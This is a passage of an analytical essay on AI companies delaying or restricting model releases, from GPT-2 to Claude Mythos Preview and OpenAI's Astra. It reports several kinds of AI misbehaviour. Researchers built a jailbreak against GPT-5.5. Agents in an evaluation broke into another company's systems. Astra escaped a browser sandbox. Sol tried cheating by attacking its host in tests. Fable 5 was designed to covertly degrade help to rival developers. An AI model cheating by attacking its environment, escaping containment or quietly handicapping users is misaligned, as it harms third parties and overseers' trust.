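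People had already used other companies' tools to do some of the damage OpenAI feared. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1 using ElevenLabs' software. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls also cover AI-generated voices. The ruling applied to every caller, whichever company's software they used.

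Microsoft and OpenAI still held back their voice-cloning systems. In mid-2024 Microsoft described an improved system, VALL-E 2, and said it had no plans to put the system in a product or open it to the public. OpenAI's Voice Engine was still in limited preview a year after its announcement. Voice cloning was a minor product for both companies, so they lost little by waiting, and a scandal over a faked voice could have hurt their main businesses. Artificial voices, by contrast, were ElevenLabs' whole business, and investors valued the company at $1.1 billion in January 2024.

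This restraint lasted, as Google's did over face search, but it no longer kept the technology from anyone willing to pay a few dollars. It may still have prevented some casual misuse, because many people who would never look for a specialist tool might have tried a cloning button in ChatGPT.

### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude mainly out of concern about how other developers would respond. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, left the company and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. By Anthropic's account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. ChatGPT came out six to eight months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

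In February 2026, Amodei explained on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once ChatGPT had started the race anyway, Anthropic felt free to launch. Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months", but said that the wait was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

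Amodei gave this account more than three years later, and it flatters Anthropic. But unlike Sundar Pichai's late explanation for Google's delay, it matches what Anthropic said much closer to the time. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had chosen to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it was careful about demonstrating advanced abilities. It said it had begun to release Claude once the model was less far ahead of what the public already had.

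It is less clear that the restraint slowed anyone. Amodei acknowledged that "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful the models were. Google had LaMDA, and OpenAI had finished training the model series behind ChatGPT in early 2022. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude, or even seen it, and built ChatGPT partly in response. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave this some support in The Atlantic in 2023, reporting that OpenAI's leaders pushed for a quick launch after the company heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Claude may have sped up the race even though the public could not use it.

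Even so, withholding Claude could still have served a purpose. A rumour can alarm one rival, but a popular public product also attracts investors, customers and every other developer. Google, for example, kept its chatbot from the public until ChatGPT succeeded. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022 and it had become similarly popular, the same rush would probably have begun a few months earlier. Amodei's estimate is therefore plausible, but nobody can check it. It is also unclear how much good those months did, since no other developer knew it had been given extra time.

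How much Anthropic lost by delaying Claude is also uncertain. An earlier release might have won the users that ChatGPT won, or it might have attracted little notice. Even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular, so Anthropic probably thought in 2022 that it was giving up less than Amodei described in 2026.

### Anthropic's recovery

Anthropic did not win back the consumer lead. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on September 29, 2026. Anthropic grew mostly by selling to businesses and programmers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's November 2 securities filing, puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million.

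Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The sale raised about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

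Unlike Google, Anthropic had no older business to support it while it caught up. Investors, including Google and Amazon, paid for much of its growth. Anthropic's history shows that a developer that depends on selling its models can survive launching second. But it launched only three and a half months after ChatGPT, when the market was still very small and investors were eager to back a competitor to OpenAI. A company that waited as long today would give up far more revenue.

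### How the cases compare

| Technology | Withheld from | First comparable release by others | Substitution time | Developer's own general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | About 6 months | November 2019 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | About 3 months | September 2022 |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | At most a few months | None by March 2025 |
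| VALL-E | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Under a month | None; no plans in 2024 |
| Claude | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 6 to 8 months | March 2023 |

These substitution times are much shorter than the five or six years for face search. None of the developers had a patent, a regulator or an agreement that could keep others out. Most of those who released first were students or start-ups. The sample probably makes restraint look shorter-lived than it is, because outsiders might never hear of a model that a developer withheld and nobody matched.

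The delays had different benefits. OpenAI's partners produced research on GPT-2 that anyone could use, while OpenAI's work on DALL-E 2's filters mainly protected people from misuse of that model. Anthropic says it used Claude for safety research, but it is hard to tell which results depended on keeping the model private. What the developers gave up differed even more. Only Anthropic held back what might have been its main product, so Claude is the best evidence among these cases that a developer will risk a large competitive penalty.

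Anthropic also said little about its model, whereas OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing the day it announced it was withholding the model. dynomight argues that keeping a system's details secret achieves little, because a demonstration already shows rivals that the system can be built. As in Ding's model of safety warnings, publicity can help defenders prepare but can also speed up rivals, so it is a poor choice when the danger is the race itself.

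A rival's release also weakens one of these reasons for waiting more than the other. ChatGPT's release almost completely removed Anthropic's reason for holding Claude back, because waiting could no longer stop a race from starting. ElevenLabs' launch only weakened the case for withholding Voice Engine and VALL-E, because each additional tool could still make impersonation easier.

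## The restricted releases and pauses of 2026

The delays from 2019 to 2024 mostly gave people time to study a danger. In 2026 developers began holding models back because the models were good at breaking into computers. Delay can do more against that danger, since software companies can use the time to repair flaws before attackers find them. But rivals were closer behind. OpenAI released a comparable model 16 days after Anthropic announced restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview.

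### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A data leak first revealed Mythos Preview to the public in March 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

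Anthropic instead gave the model to organizations that could repair such flaws, through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google, which develops rival models. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

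Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It set no date for releasing models of this class to everyone, but made release conditional on developing safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to test these safeguards on a less capable model. On June 2 it extended the project to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

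### What the defenders fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total.

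It published fuller figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects it scanned itself. Anyone may use and inspect open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it.

| Open-source flaws by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate, at all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
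| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic reasonably answered that describing an unrepaired flaw tells attackers where to look. It attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, because software developers customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it. It also admitted that its reports were adding to the load on overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

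Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. The time people had to check and repair flaws therefore limited progress more than the ability to find them did. This weakens the case for giving defenders a special model, since ordinary models could already find more flaws than volunteers could handle, but it strengthens the case for keeping such a model from attackers, because repairs were slow.

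### GPT-5.5, sixteen days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23 to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Developers could build it into their own software from the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). On April 30 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation that found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the scores.

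| Model | Success on expert-level hacking tasks | Complete takeovers of a simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | None |

The gap between the top two on the expert tasks is within the margin of error, and ten attempts are too few to separate them on the simulated network. The simulation had 32 steps and about 20 computers, and the Institute thought it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies.

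The substitution time was therefore 16 days, counting from Anthropic's announcement. Many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, so Anthropic must have decided to restrict it earlier, and counting from that decision might give a month or more. Either period gave defenders little time. Anthropic estimated that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so 16 days allowed for about one round of repairs. The model of attackers and defenders described earlier favoured a head start of 24 weeks.

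Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was still ahead at turning known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic pointed to two new academic benchmarks of this skill, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which the model ranked first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that a smaller and cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

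Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners and added stricter classifiers, separate programs that look for harmful requests. But the Institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, a technique that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, though the Institute could not confirm that the final version worked. From late April, a skilled attacker could therefore probably get roughly the kind of help that Anthropic was withholding, while the model would more often have refused a casual one.

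Both companies kept precautions in place, but they disagreed about how good safeguards had to be before release. Anthropic also waited another 47 days after GPT-5.5 came out before launching.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public on June 9. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would block some harmless requests. In early use, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

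Vetted organizations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic could therefore sell most of the model's abilities to everyone while restricting the dangerous ones.

These safeguards appear to have been stronger than the ones GPT-5.5 had in April. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models under a US government order. The section "Government rules that apply to every developer" covers this order.

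Anthropic's launch is hard to reconcile with its statements in the preceding weeks. On May 22 the company wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On June 2 it repeated that it had not yet developed them. A week later it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Work on the safeguards was presumably well advanced by June 2, and Anthropic may only have meant that it had not finished, but an outsider who relied on that day's statement would have expected a much longer wait.

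Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan also points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before the release. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in selling its best model, so the filing could have hurried the launch even if the safeguards were ready. No public evidence distinguishes between the two explanations.

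### Did cost or publicity explain the restriction?

Some observers doubted that safety was the real reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might not have had the computing power to offer the model widely. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* concluded that a shortage may have slowed Anthropic but that safety concerns shaped the final decision.

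The prices give the first explanation some support. Mythos Preview cost participants five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, which suggests it was expensive to run. Computing power was still scarce in June, when Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and restore it once the company had enough capacity.

But a company that is short of computing power can charge a high price and let customers decide whether to pay. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5. It rationed subscribers, who pay a fixed fee, and let customers who paid by the token use the model from the first day. It could have sold Mythos Preview the same way in April but chose not to. However, Fable 5 was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have made the model cheaper to run by then.

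Later events are better evidence. In late November, Claude Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted organizations, although Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the company sells to anyone. The two should need about the same amount of computing power, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain why Anthropic restricts only Mythos 5.2.

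The charge that Anthropic wanted publicity is harder to test, because a restriction can attract attention and still be justified. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. The technology newsletter Stratechery sympathized with people who accuse the company of scaremongering as marketing, but after using Fable 5, its author accepted in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the cautious release had been justified. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) had already reached the same view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

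Independent testing suggests that Anthropic did not invent the danger. The UK Institute scored Mythos Preview 20 percentage points above Opus 4.7. The Decoder argues that GPT-5.5's release shows Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. But the equal scores of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview show only that the two models were about equally dangerous. Showing that the caution was unnecessary would also require evidence that nobody did serious harm with GPT-5.5.

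One of Fable 5's original safeguards fits the critics' suspicions better. Anthropic said at launch that it would make the model less useful to people building advanced language models, because it worried about speeding up developers who might lack its precautions. Users would not have known when this was happening. The measure would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, but most of the people it hindered would have been Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic soon changed the policy to hand such requests openly to Opus 4.8.

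The best explanation for restricting Mythos Preview is thus that concern about hacking drove the decision and scarce computing power made it easier. Publicity was at least a welcome side effect.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

Dario Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, but the damage is not visible in the company's revenue. At the start of April, Anthropic disclosed annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of December, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Its figure was higher than OpenAI's, which was roughly $25 billion, for the first time, though the two companies count revenue differently.

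The restriction then covered most of the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% that quarter compared with the previous one, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth fell to about 47% in the third quarter, after the general release. Revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos Preview had been on sale, but the figures show that customers did not leave in large numbers.

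Anthropic was in a much better position than in 2022, when it held back the only Claude it had. This time it kept selling Opus models to everyone, and customers who wanted something stronger had to wait only nine weeks. The $100 million in free usage, valued at list price, was about a third of one percent of a year's revenue at the April rate, and it cost Anthropic less than that to provide. A developer with a successful second-best model can evidently afford to withhold its best one for a couple of months, but the same wait might cost much more if its second-best model is behind its rivals' models.

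### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI went further in August by slowing the development of a model as well as its release. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

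OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Its largest planned such run was still on hold while smaller runs continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

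It is unclear how much the safety framework contributed to the two-week pause. The framework requires a halt at "Critical", but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the pause from the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved. If the incident was the main cause, OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong, and a developer without such an incident might have continued. The additional restrictions on Astra from August 7 are better evidence that the framework affected OpenAI's actions.

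OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its training systems from the internet and expand its monitoring. Automated monitors now check what a model does and, where possible, how it reasons. If they detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. It will not charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so a permanent overhead of this size could eventually cost OpenAI more than the pause did.

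On August 28 the company restarted the large training run. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was its first "Critical" model. In tests by experts, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of the system.

OpenAI still said that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra soon. It planned to give the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. OpenAI thus treats "Critical" as a reason to add safeguards, and it can still sell a model that reaches that level. By November, Anthropic was comparing its own models with a version called GPT-6 Astra.

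OpenAI's test results suggest that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used known jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Comparing Astra before and after the pause would give a better idea of how much the delay achieved than comparing it with a different model.

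According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. It had already withdrawn a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them (see "Safety policies that depend on what rivals do"). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI as the more cautious company at the start of September, when both were preparing to sell shares. In April, Anthropic had been more cautious. The reversal suggests that each company's caution depends more on its latest test results and accidents than on a fixed difference in character.

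OpenAI's pause also did not lead its closest rival to pause. The commercial effect on OpenAI is impossible to isolate, because customers had never had Astra and a delay of a few weeks would be hard to detect in sales figures. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research projects involving Astra or hacking were still on hold in mid-August, so most of the immediate damage was probably to OpenAI's research schedule.

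### Whether restraint spread

The practice of restricting access to hacking abilities spread, though Anthropic did not start it alone. OpenAI had added safeguards against hacking to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, four months before Project Glasswing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it let verified security workers use the model with fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Organizations that defend critical infrastructure could apply for a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

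OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches became more alike during 2026. In April OpenAI gave everyone its new model with filters, while Anthropic gave its new model only to vetted organizations. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in June with Fable 5, and OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's in September by limiting Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a few testers. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. Both companies now sell a filtered model to the public and give vetted users a less restricted one.

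This arrangement is likely to last longer than withholding a whole model because it is much cheaper. If fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the filters, a developer keeps nearly all of its revenue. A rival that dropped its filters would gain few ordinary customers and would risk being blamed for an attack. The weakness is technical, because the filters protect the public only while they are hard to bypass, and a small team bypassed GPT-5.5's first set in six hours.

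Filters do little once a developer publishes its model's weights, as with Stable Diffusion. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. That cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

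Moonshot showed real restraint by deliberately weakening one of its model's abilities, but the effect was small. The new model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over the old one, and general programming skill probably accounts for much of what remained. The UK Institute similarly regarded the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. After Moonshot published the weights on November 4, anyone with enough computing power could train the missing material back in.

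By October, at least one Chinese company, Moonshot, had accepted that a developer should do something about hacking before release. Companies agreed much less about how much to do. Moonshot may not have been following the American companies' example, since it had its own reasons to avoid blame for an attack.

### Cryptographic weaknesses that two rivals kept secret

OpenAI and Anthropic acted most alike when they withheld findings that neither could sell. On December 5, 2026, they announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

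The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods and are not an immediate threat to the public. The UK's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

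A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, but replacing cryptography takes longer because many systems that work together have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own replacement to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organizations will probably take longer, so a secret that lasted only as long as Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview would do little to help them.

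The two companies could also hold back comparatively easily. Publishing would have brought scientific prestige but few customers, and both companies depend on the same cryptography as everyone else. This looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. The government's involvement helped too, because each company could report to an authority that was also hearing from the other. The case is therefore weak evidence that the same rivals would both hold back a profitable product.

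Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail about the research led to alarming speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some readers also had trouble telling the withheld findings from papers Anthropic had already published on possible weaknesses in post-quantum methods, which the companies say are unrelated.

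After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk, according to Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026). These two methods protect most web traffic and online banking. The Financial Times later reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. By then the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

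The announcement also showed every other laboratory that current AI models can find weaknesses of this kind, and roughly where to look. The companies presumably accepted this because organizations would not hurry to replace their cryptography without a reason. They acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Since two developers made such discoveries separately within months, a third could well do the same before most of the internet has replaced its cryptography.

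## How to tell caution from timidity

A timid firm can announce a delay in the same words as a cautious one, but it stops waiting once a rival's launch shows that the market is safe for the firm. A cautious firm should stop only when the danger has fallen or when waiting no longer protects anyone. In the stag hunt described earlier, a firm should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too, and a timid rival will probably stop as soon as some third company launches successfully. A government deciding whether it needs a law must also judge whether the delay will last.

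Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can compare what it said and did with what each motive would predict.

### Seven tests

1. Who would bear the stated harm? A firm that mentions only its brand or its sales is describing timidity. Many harms fall on both the firm and others, since a chatbot that misleads its users also embarrasses its maker, so the answer often settles little.
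2. Did the firm give its reason before or after the decision became embarrassing? A firm that explains a delay on the day it starts doesn't know how things will turn out. After a rival has succeeded, it can pick the most flattering explanation.
3. Did it name conditions for release in advance? If a firm says that a model must refuse 99% of requests for help with an attack, outsiders can later see whether the firm met that condition or dropped it.
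4. Did it use the time to reduce the danger? Repairing vulnerable software clearly counts. Improving the product is weaker evidence, because a firm that feared only embarrassment would do that too.
5. When a rival released, did the firm follow although the danger was unchanged? If it launched within weeks and could not say what had become safer, or why waiting had stopped helping, it was probably watching the market.
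6. What cost did it accept? Only costs that the firm expected count. A loss that took it by surprise is no evidence of concern for others.
7. Could anyone outside check? Developers may be reluctant to disclose test results that reveal weak safeguards, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out, so silence about testing is not reassuring.

The harm a firm says it wants to prevent deserves the least weight, because any firm can claim to be worried about the public. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit ethical commitments are evidence of ethical intent only if the firms that make them reliably act on them. A firm's actions after a rival's release, and the benefits it knowingly gave up, are harder to fake.

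### When a delay is a credible signal

The test about cost comes from the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, which explains how people with more information convey it to people with less (Nobel Prize Outreach's *A. Michael Spence*). In Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, the signal is education. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and that a level of education y costs a less productive worker y but a more productive one only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with an education level of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not get that much education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

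Lost sales cost a concerned firm as much as an indifferent one, so a delay has to work differently. The two firms differ in how much they value the harm they prevent. Let C be the profit a firm loses by waiting, B the private benefits of waiting, such as good publicity, and V the value that a concerned firm places on protecting other people. An indifferent firm waits if B is at least C, and a concerned firm waits if B + V is at least C. A delay shows concern only when an indifferent firm would not have paid for it:

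B < C ≤ B + V

Suppose that a delay costs a firm $300 million and brings publicity worth $50 million. These figures are invented. A firm concerned about safety also values the protection at $400 million, so it waits, while an indifferent firm launches. If the publicity were worth $350 million, both would wait, and a delay would not show whether a firm was concerned. If the publicity were worth $50 million but the delay cost $600 million, both would launch, so a launch doesn't prove indifference either.

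Observers rarely know these amounts, so they can only adjust their confidence that a firm is concerned. Suppose that half of all firms are concerned and that every concerned firm would delay. If 20% of indifferent firms would also delay, seeing a firm delay raises the probability that it is concerned from 50% to 83%. If 80% of indifferent firms would delay, the probability rises only to 56%.

A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. A sender can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, bear costs up front, take on costs that fall due later, or bear up-front costs that it may recover over time. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote the brief. It uses Anthropic's delay of Claude as an example of a costly signal, because the company risked losing future revenue. That reading is reasonable,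 but it depends on how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose in 2022, which nobody outside the company knows.

Publicity makes a delay less informative by raising B. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* says limited access can make a product feel more important and its maker more responsible. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab could gain corporate customers by being "the only safe lab". It cites interviews in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which was one reason they did not share crash data. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" in its marketing.

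Researchers call the general practice ethics-washing. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a review of this research, defines the term to include cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Much of the criticism concerns values pages and statements of principle, which a company can publish while giving up almost nothing. A delay is better evidence because it stops a sale. Safety publicity can also make later carelessness more damaging. PRmoment notes that reports of unauthorized access to Mythos, which Anthropic investigated, threatened the company's credibility because it had built its story around control.

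Scarce computing power lowers C, since a company loses few sales by withholding a model it could not have served to many customers. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones derived from them. The researcher thought selling the large models would be uneconomical and would let rivals train on their outputs. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. A company could therefore withhold its best model for ordinary business reasons and describe the decision as caution.

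A coming share sale can push a company toward either releasing or withholding a product. Investors want growth, so losing customers hurts more, but an accident just before the share sale could cost far more than a few weeks of revenue. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 shortly after filing for its share sale, while OpenAI slowed Astra when both companies were preparing for expected offerings. Both decisions are weaker evidence of the company's concern for others than they would have been without a planned share sale.

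### The cases compared

In the table, "unknown" means that the question can't be answered from public evidence. The face search row covers Google's and Facebook's original decisions, not Meta's later plans for its glasses.

| Case | Who would bear the harm | Reason given in time? | Conditions named in advance? | Time used to reduce danger? | After a rival's release | Cost knowingly accepted | Could outsiders check? |
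|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak's 1975 camera | Kodak | Unknown | Unknown | No danger to others | Followed years later | Little; it was not ready to sell | Partly, from the patent |
| LaMDA | Google and users | Leaders cited reputation after ChatGPT | Only general principles | Google says so | Announced Bard within ten weeks | Unknown | Very little |
| Face search | People in photos | Yes for Google; unknown for Facebook | Unknown | Unknown | Did not follow | Little | No |
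| GPT-2 | Targets of spam and fake news | Yes | No precise ones | Yes | Waited about ten weeks, then released | Little | Partly, through research partners |
| Claude in 2022 | The public, through a faster race | Published only around launch | Unknown | Anthropic says so | Followed after 3.5 months | Possibly large | No |
| Mythos Preview | Users of vulnerable software | Yes, though a leak came first | Yes, loosely | Yes | Waited 47 days, then released with safeguards | Nine weeks of some sales | Partly, through independent tests |
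| Astra | Software users and OpenAI | Yes, but after an accident | Yes | Yes | Unknown; no clear equivalent | Some weeks and extra computing | Partly, through outside testers |

Google and Facebook never offered face search, even after their rivals did. This is weaker evidence of caution than such restraint would normally be, because they gave up little revenue and avoided enormous legal risks, so a firm indifferent to safety might well have done the same.

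As evidence of caution, GPT-2 and the 2022 Claude have nearly opposite weaknesses. OpenAI explained its decision at once and let partners study the model, but it had no paying customers to lose. Anthropic may have risked its main product, but it explained itself only when it was already releasing Claude. Given its stated reason, releasing Claude after ChatGPT is consistent with caution, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it was applying this standard in 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also announced a plan to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level only if the company could meet safety standards. Such commitments would make its later decisions easier to test.

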